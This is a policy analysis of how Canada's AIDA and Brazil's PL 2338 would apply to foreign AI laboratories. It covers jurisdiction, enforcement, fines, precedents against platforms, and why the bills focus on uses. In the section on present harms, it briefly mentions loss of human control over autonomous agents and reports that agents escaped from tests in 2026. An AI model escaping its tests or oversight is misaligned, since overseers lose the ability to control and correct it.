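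| Argentina | Separate bills | No general AI law by the end of 2025 | Only through other laws, such as those on data protection and consumers |

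## Whether the bills would bind a foreign laboratory

AIDA and PL 2338 could both apply to a laboratory in California that has no office in Canada or Brazil. AIDA would have reached it through international trade. PL 2338 has little wording on companies abroad, so a Brazilian authority would also have to rely on the country's data protection, consumer and internet laws. The laboratory would have more or fewer duties depending on how its model reaches local customers, and whether it complies would depend largely on how much it would lose by leaving the market.

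### AIDA and international trade

The amendments would have limited AIDA's main part to systems and machine learning models made available "in the course of international or interprovincial trade and commerce", and to managing the operations of systems used in such trade (section 5.1 of the consolidated text by Austin and colleagues).

The limit has a constitutional reason. The Constitution Act, 1867 gives the federal Parliament power over trade and commerce, but it gives the provinces power over property and civil rights, which includes most business dealings within a province. Courts have read the federal power as covering mainly trade that crosses a provincial or national border, plus some matters that concern the economy as a whole. If AIDA had regulated every AI system in the country, a province could have challenged it. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, explained the 2022 bill's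 limit the same way and said the bill appeared to reach companies abroad.

AIDA's limit to international and interprovincial trade would not have exempted a laboratory in California, because every sale it makes to a Canadian customer is international trade. A firm in Halifax that sold a chatbot only to customers in Nova Scotia might have escaped the bill.

AIDA does not expressly state that it binds companies outside Canada. Canadian courts presume that a statute applies only within Canada unless its wording or purpose indicates otherwise, and for online services they look for a "real and substantial connection" with the country. In December 2024, the Supreme Court of British Columbia held that the province's privacy law bound Clearview AI, an American company that had collected photographs of faces from the internet, even though Clearview had no office in the province and had left the Canadian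 market in 2020. A laboratory with paying customers in Canada would have had a weaker defence than Clearview's.

Section 38 explicitly covers acts abroad. It makes it an offence to build or use an AI system with personal information that the accused knows or believes came from a crime, including an act "anywhere" that would have been a crime in Canada. Section 5.1 has no similar wording. A foreign laboratory's lawyers might have argued that the omission was deliberate, but a law on international trade that bound only the Canadian side of each sale would make little sense.

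The draft does not define "make available". A public chatbot that accepts and bills Canadian customers is plainly available in Canada. A model offered through an online interface is probably available too if a Canadian firm can open an account, although the laboratory could dispute whether the model counts as a system. If the laboratory blocks Canadian internet addresses and excludes Canada in its terms, it has a good argument that it has made nothing available there, even if some Canadians get around the block.

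It is also unclear whether a free product is part of "trade and commerce". A company that gives away a basic chatbot to attract subscribers is probably trading, but a university that posts a model for other researchers probably is not.

Section 7 also depends on who makes a general-purpose system available in international or interprovincial trade *for the first time*. Read literally, that includes a sale from California to France, so a laboratory that launched in Europe in February and in Canada in June would have had to meet the Canadian requirements by February, before it had any Canadian customers. A court would almost certainly have required some connection with Canada, which would have moved the deadline to June.

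### PL 2338 and the laws around it

Article 1 of the Senate-passed text sets general rules for AI systems in Brazil, then lists exclusions. It has no test for when a company abroad is covered, and the definition of a developer does not mention nationality or place of business. The bill does not require a foreign developer to appoint a representative in Brazil.

A Brazilian court would probably still apply the bill to a foreign laboratory that serves Brazilian customers. Most general-purpose models come from abroad, so articles 29 to 33 would bind very few companies if they covered only those established in Brazil. The laboratory could answer that when Congress wants to regulate foreign companies, it says so in the law, as it has done several times.

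| Existing source of law | When it covers a foreign company | What it could supply |
|---|---|---|
| General data protection law, 2018 | The company offers goods or services to people in Brazil, processes data about people there, or collected the data there | Control over personal data used in training and in the product; official notices can go to any local branch or office |
| Internet law (Marco Civil), 2014 | It collects data or communications in Brazil, and either serves the Brazilian public or belongs to a group with an establishment there | Brazilian privacy rules; the local branch or subsidiary is jointly liable for fines |
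| Consumer code, 1990 | The definition of a supplier includes foreign companies | Compensation for defective products and services |
| Supreme Court ruling on internet platforms, June 2025 | It provides an internet application and operates in Brazil | A representative company in Brazil with power to answer authorities and pay fines |
| Law on children's safety online, 2025 | Its product is aimed at minors or they are likely to use it | A legal representative in Brazil |

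These laws would give an authority somebody to notify and a strong argument by analogy about the AI bill's scope, but they do not contain the bill's duties. For instance, an authority can use the data protection law to stop a laboratory from training on Brazilians' messages without a legal basis, but it would need the AI bill to make the laboratory list a model's remaining risks under article 30.

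The Supreme Court's requirement to have a representative may also not apply to some foreign laboratories. The Marco Civil defines an internet application as a set of functions that people can reach through a device connected to the internet. That definition covers a chatbot and arguably an API, but not a file of parameters that a firm runs on its own machines. The ruling concerned when platforms are liable for what their users post, so a laboratory could argue that it does not extend to a company whose own model produces the text.

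The bill's copyright duties are the hardest to apply abroad. A laboratory that trains a model in California copies books and articles there, and it will argue that American law governs the copying. A Brazilian publisher would reply that the duty to pay is a condition of selling the finished model in Brazil. The EU faced the same problem. According to a recital to its AI Act, developers who sell general-purpose models in the EU must respect EU copyright law wherever they train them.

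### The laboratory's own app

Both bills would bind a foreign laboratory most fully if it sold its chatbot directly to people in Toronto and São Paulo, through a website and a phone app.

Under AIDA, the laboratory would have been both the first to make the system available and its operator, so it would have had the duties that apply before release and those that apply during operation. In Brazil, it would have all the duties of a general-purpose developer.

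Corporate structure can complicate this, because a parent company in California may train the model while a subsidiary in another country signs the contracts with users. AIDA placed its duties on the "person" who makes the system available, and the subsidiary could have claimed to be that person. It would then have had to carry out a risk assessment for which only the parent had the staff and data. A prosecutor could have argued that both companies made the chatbot available, since the parent runs the servers. PL 2338's definition fits the parent more easily because it covers whoever develops a system to put it on the market under its own name or brand.

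When no local company is in the supply chain, nobody else can take over a duty that the laboratory neglects. If the laboratory ignores a letter from the Canadian or Brazilian authority, that authority has to act against the laboratory itself or against the service.

### Access resold by a local firm

Now suppose that the laboratory's only customers in Canada and Brazil are two resellers, one in Toronto and one in Recife. They buy access through its API and sell it to local businesses as a general chatbot.

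The sale from California to Toronto is international trade, so AIDA would have applied to the laboratory if it had sold a general-purpose system. The Toronto firm would have had to pass on the plain-language description, and either company might have been the operator. If the laboratory had persuaded a court that it had sold only a model, it would have had no duties, and the Toronto firm would have had to meet all of section 7's requirements.

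Another gap arises because many businesses buy access to models from large cloud companies instead of from the laboratory. If an American laboratory sells to an American cloud company, which then sells to a customer in Toronto, only the second sale crosses a border. The laboratory could claim that it traded only within the United States and that the cloud company was the first to make the system available in international trade. That claim would fail if the laboratory also sold directly to any Canadian customer.

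Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada explained that, under the amendments, companies further down the supply chain would have to ensure compliance even where earlier ones "were not subject to AIDA". For general-purpose systems, that duty fell on the operator, so the regulator could have fined the Toronto firm if it was the operator. But a reseller with 30 employees could not have complied without the laboratory's records.

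Under Brazil's bill, the laboratory would remain the developer, and the Recife firm would be a distributor if it resold the chatbot unchanged. Article 32 would require the laboratory to cooperate with the firm. But their contract probably applies Californian law and sends disputes to a Californian court, and a firm that depends on one supplier is unlikely to sue that supplier.

If the Recife firm changes the chatbot substantially or sells it for a new purpose, it becomes a developer itself, and the ANPD can pursue it without going abroad. The consumer code makes foreign producers liable without fault for defects that injure consumers, so an injured customer in Recife could sue both companies. But most customers would sue the local one, because collecting money from it is much easier.

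### An open-weight model changed by a local firm

On the third route, the laboratory publishes its model's parameters on an American website. A local firm downloads them, trains the model further on its own data and sells the result as a general chatbot. The laboratory receives no money from the firm and may not know who the firm is.

Under AIDA, the laboratory would probably have had no duties for a general release, because the duties on model suppliers covered only models for high-impact systems. It could also have argued that a free download is not trade. The draft does not address whether the website hosting the file, rather than the laboratory, would be the one making it available.

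The local firm would normally have owed all the duties in section 7 as the first to offer a complete system. But if it was in Ontario and sold only to customers there, it could have argued that it took no part in international or interprovincial trade. AIDA's main part might then have applied to nobody in the chain, even though the laboratory and the firm were in different countries. The gap would have been fairly small, because a chatbot sold online usually has customers in several provinces. The section 39 offence of releasing a dangerous system would still have been available, because it isn't limited to international or interprovincial trade.

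PL 2338 covers this route better. Article 30 applies to developers that use free and open-source licences, and Gomes rejected an amendment that would have exempted open and free formats unless they were high-risk. But a laboratory that posts a model for anyone in the world to download has not obviously put it on the Brazilian market, particularly if it has no Brazilian customers and no Portuguese-language documents. The argument that it has done so is stronger if it advertises the model to Brazilian companies or sells them support.

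Because the Recife firm changed the model substantially, it would count as a developer and have to do its own preliminary assessment. If the firm found systemic risk, it would have to show that the training data was lawfully collected, which it could not do for data it had never seen. Individuals who run the model at home would have no obligations, because the November 2024 changes excluded their non-commercial use, according to DataGuidance, a legal information service.

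| Route | Duties under AIDA | Duties under PL 2338 | Where the chain breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory's own app | Laboratory, before and after release | Laboratory, as developer | When the authority tries to enforce an order abroad |
| Access resold by a local firm | Laboratory if it sold a system; local firm for the description, and for any neglected steps if it is the operator | Laboratory as developer; local firm as distributor, or as developer if it changes the system | Between the two companies, if the laboratory withholds records |
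| Open-weight model changed by a local firm | Usually only the local firm | Local firm; laboratory too, if publishing the file counts as putting it on the Brazilian market | At the download, after which the laboratory has no control |

### Who investigates in Canada

The AI and Data Commissioner would have been AIDA's investigator and could have used some powers without suspecting wrongdoing. Under section 14, for example, the Commissioner could have ordered a foreign laboratory to explain why it did not count its product as a general-purpose system and to provide any relevant information. Section 15.2 confirmed that such orders could cover confidential business information.

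In an audit, the Commissioner could have tested the system or model, entered business premises, copied data and ordered the company to supply specified information. The Commissioner could also have made the company pay for an independent auditor.

These powers were broad enough to obtain a laboratory's test results and try out its model, but they would have been harder to use in California. A Canadian official cannot enter a building there without American permission. The draft allowed remote entry through a telecommunications link if the owner or person in charge knew about it, but did not make clear whether this included computers in another country. A laboratory could also have refused to open the connection.

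The draft's information-sharing provisions name only Canadian bodies, such as the Privacy Commissioner and the financial regulators. The cabinet could have added others, but only to help enforce federal or provincial law. The Commissioner therefore had no clear way to exchange evidence with officials in California or the EU who might have been investigating the same model.

The minister could have suspended a service under section 17 in cases of imminent and serious harm. Under section 16, the minister could also have ordered a company, after an audit, to stop offering a system that could not be brought into compliance. Filing either order in the Federal Court would have given it the force of a court order, so a company that ignored it would have risked being in contempt.

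According to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, some stakeholders feared a conflict of interest because the same department would enforce AIDA and promote economic development. The amendments moved investigations to the Commissioner but left these orders to the minister. A minister trying to persuade a laboratory to build a data centre in Canada might therefore have hesitated to suspend its chatbot.

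AIDA did not expressly give anyone the power to make internet providers block a service. The Federal Court of Appeal upheld an order requiring providers to block a pirate television service in 2021, so a judge might have ordered them to block the service of a laboratory in contempt. An order aimed at the laboratory's conduct abroad would have been less certain to work. In 2017, the Supreme Court of Canada upheld an order requiring Google to remove a company's websites from its search results worldwide, and a federal court in California then barred enforcement of that order in the United States.

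### Who investigates in Brazil

The developer of a general chatbot would usually answer to the ANPD, which has a residual role under article 47. Senators Carlos Portinho and Mecias de Jesus proposed deleting that article because they thought it concentrated too much power. Gomes kept the role, explaining that it filled a gap without duplicating other regulators' powers, according to Senado Federal's *Ata da 24ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2024).

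The ANPD's position under the bill is not yet secure. Under Brazil's constitution, only the president may propose laws that create or reorganise executive bodies, but PL 2338 came from a senator. The government has since sent Congress a separate bill to create the national system of AI regulation and governance, which was due to accompany PL 2338 in the Chamber, as Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026) reported in May. If deputies passed PL 2338 without the government's bill, a laboratory could challenge the ANPD's authority to fine it. In *Brazil’s AI Act*, the law firm Barbieri Advogados expected PL 2338 to slip to 2027 if it was not approved by August 2026.

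Under Brazil's bill, an authority could demand a laboratory's preliminary assessment under article 12 and would presumably ask for the article 30 documents when checking compliance. The bill is less specific than AIDA about inspections and direct tests of a model. The ANPD can already audit how a company processes personal data, so it could check whether a chatbot reveals telephone numbers. It would need a legal basis in the AI law to test whether the chatbot can write malicious software.

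The original bill's penalties included partial or total suspension, either temporary or permanent, according to the Brazilian law firm BMA. Article 50 of the Senate's version keeps that penalty and applies it to developing, supplying or operating a system. Brazil can enforce an order to stop supplying a chatbot in the country through internet providers and app stores, but it would need the laboratory's cooperation to stop the development of a model in California.

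Brazil also has more potential enforcers than Canada would have had under AIDA. Public prosecutors and consumer associations can bring collective lawsuits, consumer authorities can impose their own penalties, and any judge can order a company to act and set a daily fine if it doesn't comply.

### The fines for one laboratory

Austin and colleagues confirm that a company convicted of breaking sections 6 to 12 of AIDA would have faced a fine of up to C$10 million or 3% of its gross global revenue, whichever was greater. For the offences in sections 38 and 39, the maximum was C$25 million or 5%. These limits applied on indictment, the procedure for serious cases, and lower ones applied on summary conviction, the simpler procedure. On indictment, a laboratory with C$20 billion in global revenue, including R$1 billion from Brazil, could have been fined up to C$600 million for the first group of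 offences and C$1 billion for the second.

According to BMA, Brazil's original bill set fines of up to 2% of the revenue of the company, its group or conglomerate in Brazil, excluding taxes, capped at R$50 million per breach. The Senate's text uses the same formula.

| Breach | Formula | Maximum for this laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| AIDA, sections 6 to 12, on indictment | Greater of C$10 million and 3% of global revenue | C$600 million |
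| AIDA, sections 6 to 12, summary conviction | Greater of C$5 million and 2% of global revenue | C$400 million |
| AIDA, sections 38 and 39, on indictment | Greater of C$25 million and 5% of global revenue | C$1 billion |
| AIDA, sections 38 and 39, summary conviction | Greater of C$20 million and 4% of global revenue | C$800 million |
| PL 2338, one breach | 2% of revenue in Brazil, up to R$50 million | R$20 million |

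At an assumed four reais to the Canadian dollar, R$20 million is C$5 million. The laboratory earns that in a little over two hours, and C$600 million in 11 days. The Brazilian ceiling would limit the fine only if the laboratory's revenue in Brazil passed R$2.5 billion. Beyond that point, the fine would shrink as a share of Brazilian revenue as that revenue grew.

Brazil could fine a laboratory separately for each breach. A laboratory that skipped the preliminary assessment, published no summary of its training data and left its synthetic images unmarked could face R$60 million in fines. Senator Mecias de Jesus proposed changes to article 50 that included a bar on cumulative penalties for the same conduct. Gomes rejected the amendment and four similar ones.

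The two formulas also count different companies' revenue. AIDA used the global revenue of the convicted "person", not of its whole group. If a court had convicted only a Canadian subsidiary with C$50 million in revenue, 3% would have been C$1.5 million, so the maximum on indictment would have been the fixed C$10 million. The maximum would have reached C$600 million only if the court had convicted the company that received the C$20 billion. Brazil's formula counts the whole group's revenue, but only from Brazil. That amount could be disputed if a laboratory without a Brazilian subsidiary books its sales in another country.

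AIDA's figures are also maximums for criminal fines. A prosecutor would have had to prove the breach beyond reasonable doubt, and a company could have avoided conviction under sections 6 to 12 by showing due diligence. AIDA also provided for simpler administrative penalties, but left their amounts to regulations that the government never wrote. Even after a conviction, Canada would have had to collect the fine from assets it could reach, because American courts generally do not enforce other countries' fines.

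### What Brazil has made foreign platforms do

Brazil has tested its power over foreign internet companies more than most countries have. In the best-known case, X, the social network controlled by Elon Musk, refused orders from Alexandre de Moraes, a Supreme Court justice, to block certain accounts. It then closed its Brazilian office in August 2024. Moraes ordered it to appoint a legal representative, and when it did not, he had internet providers block the service nationwide from the end of that month.

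He also froze the Brazilian bank accounts of Starlink, a satellite internet provider that Musk controls through a different company, and took about R$11 million from them towards X's fines. X briefly became reachable again in September after it rerouted its traffic, which made the block harder to apply. It then appointed a representative, blocked the user accounts and paid R$28.6 million in fines. Moraes lifted the block on 8 October.

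Telegram complied sooner. In March 2022, Moraes ordered the suspension of the messaging service, which had ignored earlier orders and had no representative in Brazil. Within days it apologised, obeyed the earlier orders and appointed a representative, and Moraes withdrew the suspension order.

A suspension is harder to sustain when many people depend on the service. Brazilian judges ordered three blocks of WhatsApp in 2015 and 2016 because it had not handed over users' data or messages. Higher courts lifted each block within about a day, partly because it affected millions of innocent users. A laboratory whose model runs inside Brazilian banks, hospitals and shops could make the same argument, because cutting off its API would also stop every product that local firms had built on it.

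A company can also give up the Brazilian market rather than comply. Rumble, an American video platform, refused to appoint a representative. Moraes suspended it in Brazil in February 2025 but could not make it comply. Rumble sued him in Florida, where the judge found that the Brazilian orders had not reached the company through the proper treaty channels and that nobody was trying to enforce them in the United States.

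The closest precedent for an AI laboratory comes from the ANPD, which used a law that does not mention AI to change how a foreign developer trained its models. On 2 July 2024 it ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' personal data to train generative AI, with a fine of R$50,000 for each day Meta failed to comply. Meta suspended its generative AI tools in Brazil later that month. The ANPD lifted the ban on 30 August, after Meta agreed to inform users better and make it easier for them to opt out.

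Meta had more to lose than most laboratories because it had an office in Brazil and well over a hundred million users there. The ANPD could also base its case on posts by people in Brazil. An order to test a model for dangerous abilities could not rely on such posts, and its only basis would be PL 2338.

For the laboratory in the example, suspension would matter far more than a fine. It earns about R$19 million a week in Brazil, so a one-week block would cost it about as much in revenue as the maximum fine for one breach. A 39-day block, as long as X's, would cost about R$107 million. Losing Brazil would cost R$1 billion a year, or 1.25% of its global revenue at the same exchange rate. The threat of that loss is enough to make the laboratory appoint a representative and write documents, but the laboratory might leave if Brazil demanded changes to a model it sells worldwide.

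## Why these countries regulate uses more than developers

The Canadian, Brazilian and Chilean bills began with rules for sensitive uses of AI, and their drafters added rules for general-purpose systems late or not at all. Ministers, drafters and lobbyists have documented some of the seven plausible explanations, while others are inferences from dates and circumstances.

### What "mostly regulate uses" gets right

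In both main bills, most duties depend on how a system is used, and few apply to a specialised system outside the lists of sensitive uses. The bills also focus on harms from ordinary uses, such as discrimination, and neither requires a test for weapons capability.

But the companies that owe these duties are often developers, such as the Recife firm with its recruitment tool. The question is why that firm takes on duties by choosing a sensitive purpose, while a laboratory takes on few extra duties by training a more capable model.

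The description also understates developers' duties. Canada's amendments set requirements for general-purpose systems regardless of how they are used. Brazil's bill requires the preliminary assessment only from developers of general-purpose and generative systems, and its copyright duties apply to commercial training at every level of risk.

Peru's law fits the description best. Chile's Senate text fits it in name only, because it defines "use" to include development and testing.

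Gomes's remark that PL 2338 regulates the use of AI rather than the technology confirms the choice but does not explain it.

| Explanation | Canada | Brazil | Smaller states | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early drafts and the European model | Good fit for the 2022 bill | Good fit for the 2023 bill | Chile borrowed the model, but not early | Dates and comparison of texts |
| Drafters' legal background | Partial fit | Good fit | Little evidence | Membership and texts; effect inferred |
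| Priority for present harms | Good fit since 2025 | Good fit throughout | Plausible | Statements by a minister and campaigners |
| Few local laboratories | Poor fit | Mixed | Plausible | Counts of models; motive inferred |
| Lobbying | Came too late to shape the text | Fits the later cuts | Little evidence | Hearings and press reports |
| Limited technical capacity | Partial fit | Partial fit | Plausible | Mostly inferred |
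| Trade pressure | Only since 2025 | Only since 2025 | Plausible, especially for Argentina | Pressure documented, effect inferred |

### Drafts that began before ChatGPT

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act banned a few practices, placed the main duties on a list of high-risk uses and had no category for general-purpose models. Canada's government introduced AIDA 14 months later, when few legislators had reason to think about chatbots. In Brazil, the Senate's commission of jurists began work in February 2022 and published its draft on 6 December (Azevedo, Buarque and Pereira, 2023), six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

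European influence is easy to see in Brazil. ITS Rio wrote in May 2024 that Gomes's text followed a version of the European law, and that Chile had taken a similar path. Azevedo and colleagues found that the original bill's liability rules resembled a European Parliament resolution of May 2022, and questioned whether they suited Brazil. There is less evidence of European influence in Canada. The government's guide to the 2023 amendments gave alignment with the EU as one reason for excluding research and development, but that does not show why the 2022 bill focused on uses to begin with.

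A drafter who followed the EU's negotiations closely could have anticipated the problem. In November 2021, a compromise text from the EU's Slovenian presidency included an article on general-purpose systems, but it mostly exempted them, so copying it would have changed little. The EU's member states agreed on a position with real duties for such systems on 6 December 2022, the day the Brazilian jurists published their draft.

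Timing does not explain why the later texts regulate uses more than developers. Chile's government introduced its bill in May 2024, two months after the European Parliament approved the final AI Act. The bill borrowed the Act's risk levels but not its chapter on general-purpose models. Canada's amendments and Gomes's reports also came well after ChatGPT, but they did add duties for developers.

In Canada and Brazil, the early start probably affected the structure of the bills most. Later drafters had to fit duties for general-purpose systems into texts that already assumed a system has a purpose. The Canadian drafters copied much of the wording for high-impact systems, which is one reason the amendments refer to foreseeable uses and never to capability.

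### Lawyers who start from the affected person

Privacy, consumer and anti-discrimination law usually start from something an organisation did to a person. A lawyer from these fields asks who made the decision, what data they relied on and how the person can challenge it. The natural remedies are rights to an explanation and to human review, which mean little until somebody has used a system to make a decision. When a lender in São Paulo uses a Californian laboratory's model to assess a loan applicant, the lender makes that decision, not the laboratory.

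The membership of Brazil's commission fits this explanation well. All 18 members were jurists. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired it, and Laura Schertel Mendes, a law professor who specialises in data protection, was its rapporteur. The other members included Danilo Doneda, who had helped write the data protection law, Miriam Wimmer, a director of the ANPD, and Claudia Lima Marques, a scholar of consumer law.

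Canada's government put AIDA in the same bill as its new privacy law for businesses and based the definition of biased output on the Canadian Human Rights Act. Chile's 2024 bill listed consumers' rights among the interests at risk and would have required incidents to be reported to the data protection agency, although the science ministry would have decided which systems were high-risk.

Brazilian deputies still draft bills this way. In June 2026 the Chamber's science and technology committee approved a separate bill on the rights of AI consumers. It covers transparency, human review of automated decisions, data deletion and audits for discrimination, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026).

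The drafters' background does more to explain which harms the bills address than who must comply with them. Data protection law applies as soon as a company collects personal data, long before it has a product, and the ANPD used that law in 2024 to stop Meta from training AI on Brazilians' posts. Consumer law makes manufacturers liable for products that others sold. Privacy and consumer lawyers therefore had familiar precedents for imposing duties on AI developers, and PL 2338's rule on lawful training data follows one of them.

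### Present harms before existential risk

Officials and campaigners have said that they put present harms first. GDA's *Brasil foca mais em risco imediato do que no ‘existencial’*, an O Globo article from 14 September 2026, reports that the emphasis in Brazil is on disinformation, manipulated images of minors, algorithmic discrimination and effects on jobs. It also reports that government technical bodies and outside experts discuss existential risk and "AI containment failure", the loss of human control over autonomous agents.

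Brazilian campaigners took this position early. In August 2023, Azevedo and colleagues described talk of human extinction, some of it from developers, as sensationalism that distracted from existing harms. They cited reports of wrongful arrests in Brazil after facial recognition errors. André Fernandes, who directs a technology law institute in Recife, also concentrated on policing in a December 2024 interview with Brasil de Fato. He feared that facial recognition would harm Black and poor Brazilians in particular, and called using AI to assess crime risk a disaster. These campaigners had local cases to cite, whereas a catastrophe caused by a frontier model was still hypothetical.

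Canada's minister, Evan Solomon, has given a different reason for leaving frontier models out of domestic law. At a press conference on 10 November 2026 (reported by Jäger), he called the possibility of an AI that "goes rogue" a real concern, then separated the domestic response from the international one. For the domestic response, he pointed to legislation on privacy, deepfakes and surveillance pricing (prices based on data about the individual customer), and to the planned regulator. For frontier models, he pointed to another $50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute and a proposed Technology Stability Board, through which countries would cooperate on testing, evaluating and releasing models and on reporting incidents.

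The model for that board is the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial rules among large economies. In September, Solomon said he had discussed an AI safety organisation with other governments, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). When reporters asked a day later whether Canada was leading these efforts, he cited the proposed chatbot rules and public investment in Bengio's work on safer AI, Karadeglija reported. An international board may be a sensible place to agree on tests, but the Financial Stability Board cannot bind companies. Its members carry out its recommendations through their own laws, so if the new board worked the same way, Canada would still need a statute to make a laboratory run the tests.

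Putting present harms first can lead to rules on developers rather than uses. Azevedo and colleagues wanted developers of generative systems to give regulators and researchers access to training data, and to report their energy use and the pay and conditions of the people who label data. They also suggested requiring developers to develop watermarks. PL 2338 now has milder provisions on training data and energy, and a duty to identify synthetic content.

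The line between present and catastrophic harm is also less clear than the Brazilian debate suggests. Azevedo and colleagues listed help with cyberattack tools among existing harms, and California's frontier law also covers some cyberattacks. Loss of control has already happened too, although so far on a small scale, when agents escaped from tests in 2026.

PL 2668/2025, the rival bill in the Chamber, shows that new bills still focus mainly on present harms. It defines high-risk AI by potential harm to rights, security, health, democracy or other important public interests, a definition broad enough to include catastrophes. It requires periodic audits of high-risk systems, but a company's own specialists may carry them out. Its harshest penalty, up to eight years in prison, is for using unlabelled AI content in cases such as fraud or election manipulation. This penalty targets the person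 who misuses the content, so the model's developer would not normally face it.

### Few local laboratories

Canada and Latin America train very few of the world's leading models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* attributes 50 notable models from 2025 to the United States, 30 to China, five to South Korea and one to Canada. The research group Epoch AI selects these models by hand for their technical advances, historical importance or citations. The report's chart covers selected countries, none of them in Latin America.

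Even Canada's figure may overstate its position. The index credits a model to a country if any of its authors works at an institution there, so the one model may not come from a Canadian company. Cohere, the most prominent Canadian developer of general-purpose models, is not among the 20 organisations in the index's chart for 2025. The index counts "notable" models, a wider category than "frontier" models. Infrastructure is also concentrated in the United States, which has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country.

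Legislators may focus on uses of AI because the banks, employers and police forces that use it are in their own countries, where voters deal with them and courts have jurisdiction over them. A duty on a laboratory in California is harder to enforce. Bill drafters may also hear less about how companies train and test models if no such company is nearby, though that hardly applies to Canada, where Yoshua Bengio and several large research institutes are based.

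However, having few laboratories could just as easily encourage a country to regulate developers strictly, since foreign companies would bear most of the cost. Under the copyright articles in Brazil's bill, for example, most of the large payers would be foreign, while many of the recipients would be Brazilian. The Rio Times' *Brazil A.I. Copyright Law Could Deter Investment, Critics Warn* describes the payment duty as stricter than the approach of the EU, Japan or the United States.

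The same article reports the industry's warning that developers would train their models elsewhere, undermining R$23 billion in government AI investment and a data-centre incentive programme. A government that hopes to attract an industry may therefore hesitate to regulate it, even if the country has little of that industry to protect. Creators' groups reply that unless payment is enforceable, AI companies will profit from their work without paying them.

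The evidence from these three countries does not support the idea that governments focused their bills on uses to protect local AI developers, though three cases are too few to prove much. If that were the reason, Canada's draft should have been the lightest, because Canada has Cohere. Instead, it was the only one that required an outside assessment of general-purpose systems, and Cohere asked the committee to move duties to its customers. Chile, which has no comparable company, proposed no special duties.

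### Lobbying by technology firms and industry

Brasil de Fato named Google, Meta and the National Confederation of Industry as the main opponents of Brazil's bill. The confederation represents many companies that use AI as well as some that develop it. Jonas Valente and Helena Martins, two researchers who favoured a stronger bill, gave more detail in an opinion article for Brasil de Fato in late November 2024. They wrote that the confederation wanted to remove protections for workers, while internet platforms and supporters of former president Jair Bolsonaro attacked the duties on social media. Some negotiators also wanted to stop regulators from adding new high-risk uses.

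According to Valente and Martins, the federal government quietly supported the bill at first, but began to favour a weaker text once the economic and industry ministries joined the talks. They suspected that business had influenced those ministries.

The text of 28 November met some of the opponents' demands. It dropped most of the rules for workers, including measures against mass dismissals, and allowed simplified duties for more kinds of projects, such as those that serve industrial policy. But it kept the regulators' power to classify more uses as high-risk.

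Most of these disputes were about uses, so companies seem to have wanted fewer duties on both uses and developers. They would have had less reason to attack the list of high-risk uses if they had wanted a bill that regulated uses instead of developers. Lobbying better explains the later cuts to developers' duties, such as the condition of systemic risk and the deleted article on generative systems, although Gomes cited freedom of expression as his reason for deleting the article. Lobbying does not explain why the copyright duties survived, since large developers strongly opposed them.

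Others besides companies wanted lighter rules. According to ITS Rio, Brazil's federal audit court warned in 2024 that the two main AI bills in Congress could endanger innovation. ITS Rio recommended that Gomes drop the fixed levels of risk and let each sector grade its own uses based on evidence. It cited an estimate from the EU's impact analysis that compliance for high-risk AI would take 4–5% of investment, and feared that small companies would sell themselves to large ones that could absorb the cost. Its proposal would have tied the law even more closely to uses, though not to protect frontier laboratories.

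In Canada, the companies raised their objections at the INDU hearings after the government had written both the 2022 bill and the amendments, so the hearings cannot have shaped the structure of either text. Earlier meetings may have influenced the government.

### What regulators are able to check

A regulator can examine a bank's credit tool with fairly ordinary skills, by asking the bank for its decisions, comparing refusal rates across groups and reading the complaints. To test whether a frontier model could help design a pathogen, the regulator would need biologists, secure facilities and probably a version of the model without its usual safeguards. Legislators who doubt their regulator could do this may prefer duties it can check.

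In 2023, Azevedo and colleagues raised the problem of capacity and were open to the ANPD overseeing AI if it received wider powers, more money, and more staff with the right expertise. In September 2025, a provisional measure made the ANPD a full regulatory agency and created 200 specialist posts, largely so that it could enforce the new law on children's safety online. In Chile, the data protection agency that would have received incident reports did not yet exist when the government introduced its bill.

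Solomon says the Canadian AI Safety Institute's work includes testing and evaluating models, so the extra money he described in November would directly increase Canada's capacity to do this.

But a law on uses also needs a lot of regulatory capacity. Regulators have to supervise banks, hospitals, employers, schools and police forces, potentially thousands of organisations with different systems. Model development is more concentrated, with five companies (OpenAI, Google, Alibaba, Anthropic and xAI) producing 54 of the 95 notable models of 2025, by Stanford HAI's count. A small team of specialists could at least read those companies' safety documents and question their tests.

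A government can also leave the testing and checking to others, as AIDA's amendments did with an outside assessor and California's law does with developers' own frameworks. Limited capacity is therefore a good reason for not promising to test every frontier model itself, but a much weaker reason for not requiring developers to test for catastrophic harm. The claim that limited capacity influenced the drafters is mostly inference, and it is most plausible for the smaller states.

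### Trade pressure and access to models

Canada published its amendments in 2023 and Brazil's Senate voted in December 2024, both before President Trump returned to office in January 2025, so fear of the tariffs that followed cannot explain either text, though it could have influenced what governments have done since.

American business groups have tried to make Brazil's AI bill, PL 2338, a trade issue. On 15 July 2025, the Office of the United States Trade Representative opened an investigation of Brazil under section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs in response to foreign practices that unreasonably burden American commerce. In its comments on the investigation, the National Foreign Trade Council (NFTC, 2025) listed the bill among several "harmful digital policy measures" that would particularly affect American companies. NetChoice, a technology trade association, complained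 of "protectionist AI regulations with licensing fees". The Computer & Communications Industry Association also criticised the bill, according to Global Voices' *A report shows that Trump’s move to investigate Brazil follows Big Tech’s interests* (2025).

The complaints were most specific about copyright. In October 2025, NFTC's *2026 National Trade Estimate (NTE) Comments* (2025) told the US government that Brazil was planning severe limits or impractical licensing requirements for training data. It also called the copyright debate in Canada concerning, although Canada had no bill on the subject. The duty these groups most objected to would therefore fall on developers, but it was a duty to pay authors rather than to test for dangerous capabilities.

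The US government has not based its trade action against Brazil on the AI bill. Its annual report on trade barriers, published on 31 March 2026, has eight pages on Brazil. According to The Rio Times (2026), the main targets were Pix (the central bank's instant payment network), a proposed digital competition law, taxes on small parcels and regulation of social media. On 15 July, USTR (2026) announced a 25% tariff on certain Brazilian goods. It cited digital trade, ethanol and deforestation, among other subjects, but did not mention the AI bill.

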